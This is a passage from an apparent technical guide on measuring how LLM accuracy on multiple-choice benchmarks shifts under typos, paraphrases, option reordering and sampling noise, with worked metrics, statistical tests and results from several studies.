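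A multiple-choice judge has a simpler task than any of these. Checking whether a reply matches option A takes no opinion and little knowledge, so the judge's decisions should be more stable. Hua and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa between the judge and the majority of three people was 0.98 on ARC-Challenge and GPQA and 1.00 on OpenbookQA, but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where models answer questions about stories in their own words. The three people agreed with one another only slightly better on NarrativeQA, at 0.69.

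The choice of judge still mattered in one case. On ARC-Challenge, Gemini 2.0 Flash's standard deviation across templates was 2.0 points when it graded its own answers and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini graded them.

A tester can avoid most of these problems by using the same judge and instructions for every version and by choosing a judge that is not among the models under test. The judge should also see the original question, because a misspelled or padded one might confuse the judge as well as the model. A tester who reorders the options also has to update the correct letter in the answer key.

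### Measures of robustness on a small example

Suppose a tester gives a model five questions, each in four versions. In the table, 1 means a right answer and 0 means a wrong one.

| | Original | Typo | Paraphrase | Reordered | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Question 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
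| Question 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| Accuracy drop | | 0 | 0 | 20 points | |
| Flips | | 2 | 0 | 3 | |

The most common measure is the accuracy drop, which is the original accuracy minus the accuracy on a perturbed version. Its main weakness is that changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the typo column, the answer to question 3 changed from right to wrong and the answer to question 4 from wrong to right, so the drop is zero even though two of the five answers changed. Counting these flips reveals the changes, and it is best to report the two directions separately.

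Two measures describe the worst case. One is the accuracy of the worst version, which is 40% here. The other is all-variants accuracy, the share of questions that the model gets right in every version. This is 20% here, because only question 1 qualifies, and it can never be higher than the accuracy of the worst version.

Both figures can only fall or stay the same as the tester adds versions, so a study with ten versions will tend to report a worse result than one with four. Romanou and colleagues, for example, report the largest drop within each group of perturbations, which tends to make larger groups look worse.

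Consistency ignores the key and asks whether the model gives the same answer each time. Nalbandyan and colleagues count the pairs of versions that received the same answer:

consistency = average over questions of (pairs with the same answer ÷ all pairs).

Four versions of a question make six pairs. Consistency cannot be calculated exactly from the table because it does not record which wrong option the model chose. With four options per question, consistency would be 63% if the model chose the same wrong option every time it missed a given question, and 40% if its wrong answers varied as much as possible. When the options are reordered, the tester has to compare the text of the chosen options instead of their letters.

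A model can be consistent and still inaccurate. In *SCORE*, Qwen2 7B had low accuracy on MMLU-Pro but gave the most consistent answers when only the random sampling changed, with 92.5% of answer pairs matching.

Instability and worst-tail degradation come from Zhang and colleagues, who use a question's chance of a right answer instead of a single mark. For question i, let

Δᵢ = average chance of a right answer over the perturbed versions − chance on the original.

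Then

instability = average of |Δᵢ| over all questions,

worst-tail degradation = −(average of Δᵢ over the worst K% of questions).

They use K = 10. In the example, treating the marks as probabilities, Δ is 0 for question 1, −1/3 for question 2, −2/3 for question 3, +2/3 for question 4 and 0 for question 5. The average is −6.7 points, which looks mild. Instability is 33 points because it uses absolute values, so questions 3 and 4 don't cancel out. Worst-tail degradation is 67 points, the loss on question 3 alone, because a tenth of five questions rounds up to one.

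The last measure separates hard questions from unstable ones. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of all the marks Y in two:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt.

If pᵢ is the share of versions in which the model gets question i right, and p̄ is the average of these shares, then

V_item = average of (pᵢ − p̄)²,

V_prompt = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

V_item is large when the model reliably gets some questions right and others wrong, while V_prompt is large when the result depends on which version the model is given. For a single question, V_prompt is zero if the model always answers correctly or always answers incorrectly, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the model is right half the time.

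In the example, p̄ is 0.55. The squared differences are 0.2025, 0.04, 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.3025, so V_item is 0.11. The five values of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) are 0, 0.1875, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so V_prompt is 0.1375. The total is 0.2475, and the brittleness share is 0.1375 ÷ 0.2475, or 56%.

This share can mislead when models differ in accuracy. Suppose the example had ten more questions whose answers never change. If the model got five right and five wrong, the brittleness share would be 18%. If it got all ten right, the share would be 36%. The same three questions are unstable in both cases, but the more accurate model looks twice as brittle because it has fewer wrong answers, so its scores differ less between questions. V_prompt is 0.046 in both cases, so a tester who compares models should report it along with the share.

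### High accuracy with low all-variants accuracy

These measures can diverge widely on medical exams. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on seven versions of questions from MedQA, Indian medical entrance exams and the medical parts of MMLU. One version was the standard question. The other six each moved the right answer to position D, removed the option letters, replaced the letters with Roman numerals, asked for the three wrong options, replaced the right answer with "None of the provided options", or removed the options altogether.

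| Model | Average accuracy over the seven versions | All-variants accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.1% | 8.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B have almost the same average accuracy, but the share of questions answered correctly every time is 8.5 percentage points higher for GPT-OSS-120B. A hospital that wanted a model whose answer does not depend on how someone formats the question would see no reason to prefer GPT-OSS-120B if it compared only average accuracy.

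Sensitivity to form explains only part of the gap between the columns. Three of the versions also change the task, although Cocchieri and colleagues call them all semantically equivalent. One requires the model to name three wrong options, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. Another includes "None of the provided options", which requires the model to reject everything else, and a third removes the options, so the model has to produce the answer itself. GPT-5-mini scored only 64% on the "none" version, so its all-variants accuracy could not exceed 64% however well it did on the other six. Its score of 58% is not far below that limit.

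The study also ran each version only once. A model with a 95% chance of getting any question right on each attempt would get all seven of seven attempts at the same text right for only about 70% of questions (0.95⁷). A low all-variants accuracy therefore means little until the tester has also asked the original question the same number of times.

### Repeated sampling and the noise floor

Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so they may give different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At zero the model always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable ones more often.

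Average accuracy reveals little about how consistently a model answers each question. Nalbandyan and colleagues ran each model five times on the same questions at a temperature of 0.7, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random choices. Accuracy barely changed for most models, but Llama 3.1 405B, the most accurate model in the study, gave the same answer all five times to only 73.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 37.9%, although its accuracy varied by just 2.3 points.

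In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models the MMLU questions that Gema and colleagues had checked, repeating each question ten times. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3 8B averaged 59.0% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across the ten runs, but it gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on only 53% of the questions. At a temperature of 1.0, that share fell to 11%. For the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, it was 98% at a temperature of 0.3 and 94% at 1.0.

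A model's marks can change between runs even when the question stays the same. If a model has a 90% chance of getting a question right, two runs will give different marks 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). At a 50% chance, they will differ half the time. The noise floor is a measure's value when only the sampling differs, and testers need to know it before attributing any changes to a typo.

The simplest way to estimate the noise floor is to ask the model the original questions twice and compare the two runs as if one of them were perturbed. More runs reduce the noise but do not eliminate it. With 20 runs in each set, a question that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly will still show an average absolute change of about 12.5 percentage points when nothing has changed.

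Zhang and colleagues ran the original question 20 times and each of ten perturbed versions twice. To estimate how much instability comes from sampling alone, they drew answers at random from the 20 original runs and treated some as answers to the original question and the rest as answers to the ten perturbed versions. They repeated the draw, averaged the resulting instability and subtracted that average from the measured instability.

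They caution that the corrected figure is not an exact estimate of the effect. When a question really changes by 40 points, random noise raises the measured change about as often as it lowers it, so subtracting the whole floor removes too much. Worst-tail degradation needs special care because the worst tenth will always include questions whose scores fell only by chance. One remedy, which Zhang and colleagues also tried, is to choose the worst questions with one set of runs and measure the loss on another.

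Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so their V_prompt includes sampling noise. For models that answer with some randomness, they describe it as an upper limit on the perturbations' effect.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the random variation, but a stray space can still change an answer when the top options have nearly equal probabilities. It is worth recording the probabilities where available, or sampling at a higher temperature, to see which answers could easily change.

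### Whether a drop in accuracy is larger than chance

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of noise in a score. Prediction noise comes from the random choices the model makes on a given question, and repeated sampling reduces it. Data noise comes from which questions happen to be in the test, and asking the same questions again does not help. For an accuracy drop measured on the same questions in both versions, the two combine as

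standard error = √((C + S/k) / n),

where n is the number of questions and k is the number of runs of each version. C is the variance, across questions, of the true change in the chance of a right answer. S is the sampling variance of the difference between two single runs.

For example, with 500 questions, C = 0.01 and S = 0.2, the 95% margin of error is ±4.0 points if each version is run once and ±1.5 points if each is run ten times. A typo effect of 2 or 3 points would be clear with ten runs but undetectable with one.

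The formula assumes a paired comparison, in which the tester compares the two versions question by question. Pairing removes the variation due to some questions being harder than others. Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly. After someone adds typos, 40 right answers turn wrong and 28 wrong answers turn right, so it now gets 388, a drop of 2.4 percentage points. The margin of error on that drop is ±3.2 points with pairing, compared with ±5.1 if the tester treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions.

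McNemar's test is the usual test for paired marks. It uses only the questions that flipped:

statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c),

where b is the number that went from right to wrong and c the number that went from wrong to right. Here it is 12² ÷ 68, or 2.12, which gives a p-value of about 0.15. So if typos were equally likely to push an answer either way, a gap of 12 or more would still turn up about 15 times in 100. By the usual standard of 5 in 100, the test has not shown that typos lower the model's accuracy. It has not shown that they are harmless either, because the range that fits the data runs from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 5.6. With the same proportions of flips, just over 900 questions would have been enough to reach the 5% standard.

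To tell whether the 68 flips are unusual, the tester has to compare them with the noise floor, because McNemar's test doesn't measure this. If two runs of the original questions differ on 65 answers, the typos probably had almost no effect. If they differ on 10, the typos changed dozens of answers, even though the net drop is small.

A tester who tries many perturbations also has to allow for chance results. If 20 perturbations are harmless, about one will still appear to have an effect at the 5% level. Holm's method uses a stricter standard to account for this. With four tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 4, the next below 0.05 ÷ 3, the third below 0.05 ÷ 2 and the last below 0.05, and the procedure stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Bellibatlu and colleagues used this method to test whether rewording lowered their judges' performance by more than 2 points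 on each of four tasks. For choosing the better of two responses, the p-value was 0.042. This would have been significant in a single test, but as the third smallest of the four it had to be below 0.025, so they did not claim the effect.

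## Misspelling and rewording the question

Published estimates of how misspelling and rewording affect a model's accuracy range from a small gain to a loss of more than 15 points. Much of that range comes from how the researchers changed the questions. Some swap a few letters, while others have a language model replace words throughout the question, including the names of theories in the answer options.

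### Ways to change the wording

| Change | The apple question afterwards | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyboard errors | A shop has 40 applrs. It sells 10 in the mornng and 5 in the afternoon. How many remain? | One slip can produce a different real word |
| Dropped small words | Shop 40 apples. Sells 10 morning 5 afternoon. How many remain? | "Falls to 10" and "falls by 10" become the same |
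| Merged or split words | A shophas 40 ap ples. It sells 10 inthe morning and 5 in the after noon. How many remain? | Phrases such as "greater than" can fall apart |
| Second-language English | Shop have 40 apple. In morning it sell 10, in afternoon it sell 5. How many apple stay? | Simple vocabulary can lose a technical distinction |
| Synonyms | A store holds 40 apples. It vends 10 in the morning and 5 in the afternoon. How many are left? | Many technical terms have no synonym |
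| Changed syntax | 10 apples are sold in the morning and 5 in the afternoon by a shop that has 40. How many remain? | The new sentence can be ambiguous |
| Free paraphrase | If a shop with 40 apples sells 10 before lunch and 5 after it, how many does it still have? | The rewriter may add or drop a fact, or make the question easier |

A short program can make the first three changes. The others usually need a language model. For synonyms, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite each question and list every word it had replaced. A person can check such a list faster than they can compare two full texts.

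The syntax changes start with a parser, a program that labels the subject, verb and objects of a sentence. These labels show which of eight grammatical changes the sentence allows. The software picks one of those changes at random, and Llama rewrites the sentence to match. For example, "The nurse gave the patient the drug" becomes "The nurse gave the drug to the patient".

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied second-language English in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*. They used Trans-EnV, software that rewrites standard English as a learner with a given level and first language might write it. They covered eight first languages but only beginner-level English, partly to make the effect as large as possible, so their results are weak evidence about fluent second-language speakers.

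### Realistic typing errors

The simplest typo program picks letters at random and replaces them with other random letters. People don't type like that. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a program called MulTypo that follows what earlier research found about typing mistakes. It works in five steps:

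1. Multiply the number of words by the chosen typo rate to get the number of errors. The apple question has 19 words, so a rate of 10% gives two errors and a rate of 70% gives 13.
2. Pick a word. Longer words attract more errors, so the chance of picking word i is √(length of i) ÷ (sum of √length over all words). "Afternoon" is about twice as likely as "in".
3. Pick a letter in the word. People rarely get the first letter wrong, so it has a weight of zero. The weights then rise from 0.1 for the second letter to 0.2 for the last. In "apples", the final "s" has a 27% chance.
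4. Pick an error. Replacing the letter, leaving it out and swapping it with its neighbour have a chance of 28.25% each, and adding a letter has 15.25%. A replacement comes from the key directly to the left or right, and swaps only happen between letters that a touch typist types with different hands.
5. Halve the word's weight before picking the next one, so that the errors spread out.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested whether MulTypo's errors look real by showing people 15 sentences from MulTypo and 15 with the same kinds of error placed without regard to the keyboard. On average, English readers found 10 of the MulTypo sentences natural, but only about 5 of the others. Sentences with more errors looked less natural in both sets.

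The score also depends on which program adds the errors. Qwen3 4B, a small open model, lost more accuracy to random errors than to MulTypo's. The difference was statistically significant on a four-option reading test and on maths problems, but not on a translated version of MMLU. Testers who use random errors will therefore tend to overstate the harm from typos.

The typo rate matters even more. If the 2.3% error rate in the mobile typing study is per character, about 11% of five-letter words contain an error, which is close to a MulTypo rate of 10%. *Brittlebench* gives each word a 50% chance of a typo by default, and its settings allow several errors in one word. That is useful as a stress test, but few people make that many typos.

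### Which words to protect

MulTypo protects numbers, both as digits and as words, because a typo in a number can change the correct answer.

A typo in a word can change a question's meaning, just as a changed number can. On an English keyboard, "i" is next to "o", so one slip turns "peroneal" into "perineal". The first word refers to a nerve in the leg and the second to the area between the legs, so the typo may change the answer to an anatomy question. MulTypo's list would not prevent this. A program that deletes small words can also change the meaning, because standard lists of such words often include "not", "before" and "more".

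A tester should protect at least:

- numbers, units, formulas and code
- negations and comparisons, such as "not", "except", "at least" and "before"
- names and technical terms that one wrong letter turns into another real name or term
- any word that the question is about, for instance in a question on spelling or grammar.

Leaving every technical term intact would make the test too easy, though. Real users probably misspell drug names more often than "the", and these errors also do the most harm. Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, altered medical abstracts, had a model classify them, and then looked through the results. Changing prepositions rarely mattered, but changing key medical terms lowered performance. One solution is to run two versions of the test, one with the technical terms intact and one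 with misspellings that an expert has confirmed are still recognisable.

A tester also has to decide whether to change the options or only the stem. Liu, Zhao and colleagues put typos in the options, whereas Hu and colleagues changed only the stem. When both change, a wrong answer may be due to the changes in the stem or to those in the right option.

### Checking that the meaning survived

The most direct way to check that a changed question still has the same answer is to give it, on its own, to someone who knows the subject and see whether they arrive at the answer key. Most studies use an easier check. For Romanou and colleagues, three experts checked the questions with typos, dropped words, merged words and split words, and they saw each changed question beside the original. Someone who has just read "peroneal" in the original may not notice that "perineal" in the changed version is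 a problem, so this kind of check probably misses some broken questions.

Romanou and colleagues used two other checks. They compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. The similarity between the original and changed questions averaged 0.96, where 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. This is weak evidence that the meaning stayed the same, because adding "not" to a long question may barely change its embedding. Three people also rated the quality of the paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. But a good paraphrase can still lose the detail that separates two answer options.

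The possible damage from broken questions is easy to estimate:

accuracy drop due to broken questions = q × (a − g),

where q is the share of questions that the change has broken, a is the model's accuracy on the originals and g is its accuracy on the broken versions. If the model has to guess among four options, g is 25%. If the change has given the question a different right answer, g can be close to zero.

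Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 79% on Brittlebench's original questions and lost 4.3 points to typos. If the LLM judge was right that only 0.2% of the changed questions had lost something essential, broken questions explain about 0.1 points of that loss. If the true figure is nearer the 6% that the human labels may imply, they explain about 3.2 points, or most of it.

### What Brittlebench found

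Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and six open ones from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They ran GPT-5 at its minimum reasoning setting. They describe the models as answering directly, but the models may have reasoned before giving a letter. The six exams were MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA, MathQA (maths word problems) and LogiQA (logic questions).

The table shows the average original score of five of the models and how many points they lost. A minus sign means the score rose. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases.

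| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original score | 78.6% | 74.0% | 81.5% | 66.4% | 43.5% |
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Small words dropped | 4.6 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Runs of spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 9.4 |
| Words merged | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Words split | 1.9 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 6.3 |
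| Spaces around punctuation | 0.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| Paraphrase, new words | 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −2.7 |
| Paraphrase, new syntax | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −1.8 |
| Paraphrase, no restrictions | −0.1 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −3.2 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 1.9 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 21.6 |

The paper's summary reports only the worst result in each group of changes. Claude lost 6.5 points and GPT-5 lost 9.3 for word-level changes (the first six in the table), and they lost 0.4 and 5.7 for paraphrases. These figures overstate the typical effect. Averaged over the six word-level changes, Claude lost 3.2 points and GPT-5 lost 5.5. GPT-5's worst word-level result came from typos, while Claude's came from runs of up to ten spaces scattered through the text, which hardly anyone would type.

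The largest loss in the main results came from punctuation rather than wording. Llama 3.1 8B lost about 21 points when the prompt had five quotation marks at each end.

GPT-5's losses look odd because every change in the table except the quotation marks lowered its score by at least 3.5 points, even extra spaces around punctuation, which barely affected the other models. Since the losses are so widespread, part of each could come from a difference between the run on the original questions and the later runs. If that difference accounted for 3.7 points of each loss, typos would lower GPT-5's score by 5.6 points and paraphrases by between 1 and 2. GPT-5's original score also looks suspiciously low next to the 75.7% that Qwen3 4B, a far smaller model, scored on the same questions. GPT-5 hardly reasoned in this test, but it is still unlikely to know less than a model of that size, so the scorer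 may have failed to read some of its answers.

Claude's losses also depend on how they are calculated. Typos, dropped words and runs of spaces lowered its score by 5.1 points on average in the table, but by only 2.8 when it answered without reasoning in the separate test of written reasoning. That test left out unreadable answers and pooled all the questions, so MMLU, by far the largest exam, counted most. On MMLU alone, typos lowered Claude's score by about 2 points.

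The six exams gave quite different results, so the averages are uncertain. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the exams, the 95% range for the worst word-level loss was 4 to 10 points for Claude and 4 to 17 for GPT-5.

The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B fell fairly steadily as the number of typos per question increased. Extra spaces and line breaks had small, irregular effects, while quotation marks lowered accuracy more as their number increased.

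The researchers tested Qwen3 8B on MMLU questions with pairs of changes to see whether the effects compound. Most pairs did more harm than either change alone, and the worst lowered the score by about 45 points. The order also mattered, because adding typos to text with split words gives a different result from splitting words that already have typos. The second change rarely offset the harm from the first.

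The brittleness share, the part of the variation in scores that comes from the form of the questions, was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. These shares apply only to this set of changes, and the open models would probably look much steadier if it left out the quotation marks.

The share was above half for two exams, MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues suggest that modern models have reached similar levels of knowledge on these exams and now differ mainly in robustness. That is plausible for MMLU, but on GPQA guessing is at least as likely an explanation, because a model that doesn't know the answer can easily switch options after any change to the prompt. Hua and colleagues likewise found the least stable answers on GPQA.

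On individual exams, a single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. When scores were averaged over all six exams, neither typos nor dropped words changed the order. The changes in ranking on a single exam were usually modest. With typos, the rank correlation averaged 0.82, about what three swaps of neighbouring models would give. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the rankings more, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63.

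Kostić and colleagues found even more stable rankings on MMLU. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of models and equals 1 if no pair changes order. For their 23 models, τ was 0.98 after synonym replacement and 0.99 after changes in syntax. The models scored from 13% to 86% on the original questions, so most were too far apart to change places. Small changes to the questions mainly reorder models with similar scores.

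### How much of the harm comes from the tokens

A misspelled word often reaches the model as unfamiliar tokens, and the model has to recover the word from these tokens and the context. This may also be why Qwen3 4B did better with MulTypo's errors than with random ones. Liu, Zhao and colleagues suggest that models' training text contains errors like MulTypo's. If so, the tokens are not entirely new to the model.

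Brittlebench's results suggest that unfamiliar tokens are only part of the problem. For seven of the eight models, dropping small words reduced performance more than twice as much as either splitting or merging words did. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, which lost about the same from split words as from dropped ones. If unfamiliar tokens did most of the harm, splitting and merging should reduce performance more, because they produce such tokens while keeping every letter in place, whereas dropping words leaves the spelling of the remaining words unchanged.

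The comparison is not exact, because the program splits or merges only about 30% of the words. Still, most of the models seem to cope well with split or merged words as long as all the letters are there. They have more trouble when letters or words are missing, which is also when a person has to guess.

Models can also copy broken words from a question into their answers. On HumanEval, a programming test, word-level changes lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 37% to 1%. The models often repeated faults such as "numbe r" for "number" in their code, which then failed to run. A multiple-choice exam cannot reveal this failure because the model only has to give a letter.

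### Ordinary typos and beginner's English

English typos at realistic rates do little harm to strong models. Liu, Yang and colleagues applied MulTypo and Trans-EnV to MMLU, separately and together. The figures for beginner's English are averages over the eight native languages.

| MMLU version | ChatGPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 85.7% | 83.6% | 69.2% |
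| Typo rate of 10% | 84.9% | 81.6% | 68.6% |
| Typo rate of 70% | 80.8% | 77.3% | 62.6% |
| Beginner's English | 70.4% | 67.2% | 56.4% |
| Beginner's English, typo rate of 70% | 66.0% | 62.7% | 50.9% |

ChatGPT-5.2's score fell by less than a point at a typo rate of 10% and by 5 points at 70%. The 5-point drop is about half of GPT-5's drop from typos in Brittlebench.

Rewriting the questions in beginner's English lowered scores far more, by 15 points for ChatGPT-5.2. The loss ranged from 12 points for French speakers' English to 17 for Arabic speakers'. Some of the rewritten questions may no longer have had enough information to answer, so the loss doesn't by itself show that chatbots serve these users badly. MMLU includes college-level law and medicine, and it's hard to put such questions into beginner's English without losing a distinction. By the formula above, a quarter of the questions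 would have to be unanswerable to explain the whole loss. Liu, Yang and colleagues report no check of their own on whether the rewritten questions could still be answered. People who take a law exam in a second language also tend to know more than beginner's English.

Typos and beginner's English together lower scores by slightly less than the sum of their separate effects. At the highest typo rate, ChatGPT-5.2 lost 19.7 points with both, while its separate losses add up to 20.2. The paper reports a much larger gap for this model, about 11 points on average, but the scores in the paper do not support that.

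The paper reports a similar gap for a fourth model, Llama 3 8B, and this one probably comes from a wrong baseline. It lists Llama's original score as 69.2%, the same as Qwen's. Measured against that score, Llama appears to lose 10.5 points at a typo rate of 10%, whereas the other three models lost 2 points or less. If Llama's true original score was nearer 60%, its losses would be similar to theirs.

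Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models of up to 13 billion parameters in twelve languages. Across their English tasks, a typo rate of 10% lowered the average score of the Qwen models from 62.3 to 58.8 and that of the OLMo models from 57.5 to 55.8, but the Gemma models' average rose from 56.4 to 57.5. Scores often fell further in other languages. Qwen's score in Bengali, for example, fell from 38.3 to 31.6.

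Larger models usually lost less. Across all tasks and languages, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its original score and the largest 3.7%. The Qwen models did not follow this pattern, since the smallest and largest both lost 5.7%.

### Why paraphrase is harmless in some studies and harmful in others

Kostić and colleagues found that replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by 7.7 points on average, while changing the syntax lowered it by only 1.6. They conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on abstract knowledge of grammar. In Brittlebench, however, changing the words barely lowered accuracy for any model except GPT-5.

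The choice of models can't explain the difference, because both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. With synonyms, the 70B model lost 9.3 points in the first study and 0.8 in the second, while the 8B model lost 8.1 points in the first and gained 2.7 in the second. Brittlebench's figures are averages over six exams and the other study's are for MMLU alone, but the studies differed more in how the researchers rewrote the questions.

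Kostić and colleagues print an example. The original asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the right option is "Hierarchy of needs". After the synonym replacement, the options are:

> A Equilibrium regulation
> B Objective-establishing
> C Anticipation-benefit
> D Ladder of necessities

Llama was told to keep technical terms, but it replaced the names of all four theories. A student who knows Maslow would probably still choose D. But "Anticipation-benefit" isn't the name of a theory, and a student who wanted to rule it out would first have to guess that it replaced "Expectancy-value". The options stayed the same in the version with changed syntax. The gap between 7.7 and 1.6 points may therefore depend less on whether the words or the grammar changed than on whether the options kept their names.

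Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the question, and people rated nearly all the paraphrases as good. Kostić and colleagues used a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B and report no human check. The choice of rewriting model can't be the whole explanation, because the same Llama model also made the harmless syntax changes.

A language model's paraphrase can even make a question easier. Romanou and colleagues point out that a model tends to standardise the language when it paraphrases, and that models may do better on text written by another model. This could explain why the two Llama 3.1 models gained 2 to 3 points from most of the paraphrases. A stable score on GPT-4o's paraphrases therefore doesn't show that a model can handle the different ways people would ask the same question.

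The pattern of losses across the 23 models also fits the idea that the synonyms broke some questions. If they had made 17% of the questions unanswerable and done nothing else, the formula predicts these losses:

| Model | Original score | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 10.4 points | 9.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 6.4 points | 8.1 points |
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.3 points | 2.7 points |
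| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.7% | 0.1 points | 0.9 points |

The fit is rough, and a real weakness shared by all models could produce the same pattern. But one would expect strong models to understand an unusual synonym more often than weak ones, and they didn't. All 18 models that scored above 60% lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points.

This also bears on the study's finding that larger models are less robust on MMLU. The correlation between model size and drop in score was 0.84. Most of that correlation comes from the smallest models, which scored so little above guessing that their scores could hardly fall. On the study's other two tests, which have no answer options, larger models' scores tended to fall less.

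Running a rewording test three times, changing only the stem, then only the options, then both, shows which change lowers accuracy. If nearly all the drop in accuracy comes from the options, the rewording has probably removed technical terms that the question depends on. An expert should then check the replacements before anyone draws conclusions about how the model understands language.

### When performance holds up or improves

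Joshi and colleagues report that performance was stable or better in 151 of 270 cases (56%) when the text contained errors, though they had expected errors to do harm. They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older type of language model trained on medical text. The models judged the sentiment of tweets and sorted medical abstracts by disease, and GPT and Llama also answered questions about medical notes. None of these tasks is a multiple-choice exam, though the first two have a fixed set of answers. The errors were typos, words replaced by similar-sounding ones, and missing words, each at three strengths.

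The 270 cases are not separate experiments, because the study counts accuracy, precision, recall and a combination of the last two as four cases. There were 72 combinations of model, task, type of error and strength. Counting each of them once gives 40 that were stable or better, which is also 56%:

| Error | Better | Stable | Worse | Lost more than half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
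| Words that sound alike | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Missing words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

"Stable" here means a fall of less than 5% of the original score, so a model that scores 80% could lose almost 4 points and still count as stable. By the same rule, Claude's losses to merged and split words in Brittlebench would count as stable, and its loss to typos, at 5.4% of its original score, would be just over the limit. The two studies differ more in how they describe the effect than in how large it is. In both, missing words did more harm than most other changes, although Joshi and colleagues removed nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs instead of small words.

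Some of the improvements can be explained without robustness. One abstract describes gallbladder cancer, and the choices included "neoplasm" (a tumour) and "digestive system disease". The model chose "neoplasm", a reasonable answer, but the answer key has "digestive system disease". When the researchers garbled words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model switched to "digestive system disease" and was marked correct. The errors hid the evidence for an answer that was arguably just as good, so the score rose even though the model had less information.

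## Changing the order, labels and length of the options

Changing the order, labels or length of the options can alter a model's answer, even when the stem and the correct answer stay the same. For example, if the correct answer is that a shop has 25 apples left, a tester can move that option from first to last, change its label from A to 1, or write "25 apples" instead of "25".

### How to run the test

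Four options can appear in 24 different orders. Running an exam 24 times is expensive, so testers usually pick a cheaper method:

- A random shuffle gives each question one of the 24 orders.
- A reversal puts the last option first and the first one last.
- A rotation moves every option down one place and the last one to the top. Four rotations put each option in each position once.
- Placing the key means running the exam with the right option first in every question, then second in every question, and so on.

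The last method measures the effect of position most directly. If a model's score ranges from 79% to 85% depending on where the right option is, its placement gap is 6 points.

To test the effect of labels, the tester keeps the options in the same order and replaces A to D with numbers, Roman numerals or symbols. To test the effect of length, the tester adds or removes words that don't change which option is right.

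### Telling a preferred position from a preferred label

A model that is unsure may favour a particular letter or a position in the list, and one run of an exam can't show which. In *PageRecall* (2026), a study of answering questions from scientific papers, a system chose D, which was always the last option, for 22 of 50 questions, although the right answers were probably spread about evenly.

Rotating the options doesn't settle the matter, because whatever comes first is still labelled A. The tester has to move the labels separately from the text:

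| What moves | Options as printed | Position of 25 | Label of 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | A 25, B 30, C 35, D 15 | First | A |
| Text only | A 15, B 35, C 30, D 25 | Last | D |
| Text and labels | D 15, C 35, B 30, A 25 | Last | A |
| Labels only | D 25, C 30, B 35, A 15 | First | D |

Suppose the tester does this for a whole exam in which every right option starts in first place. If s(last, A) is the score with the right option last and labelled A, then

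position effect = ½ × [s(last, A) − s(first, A) + s(last, D) − s(first, D)],

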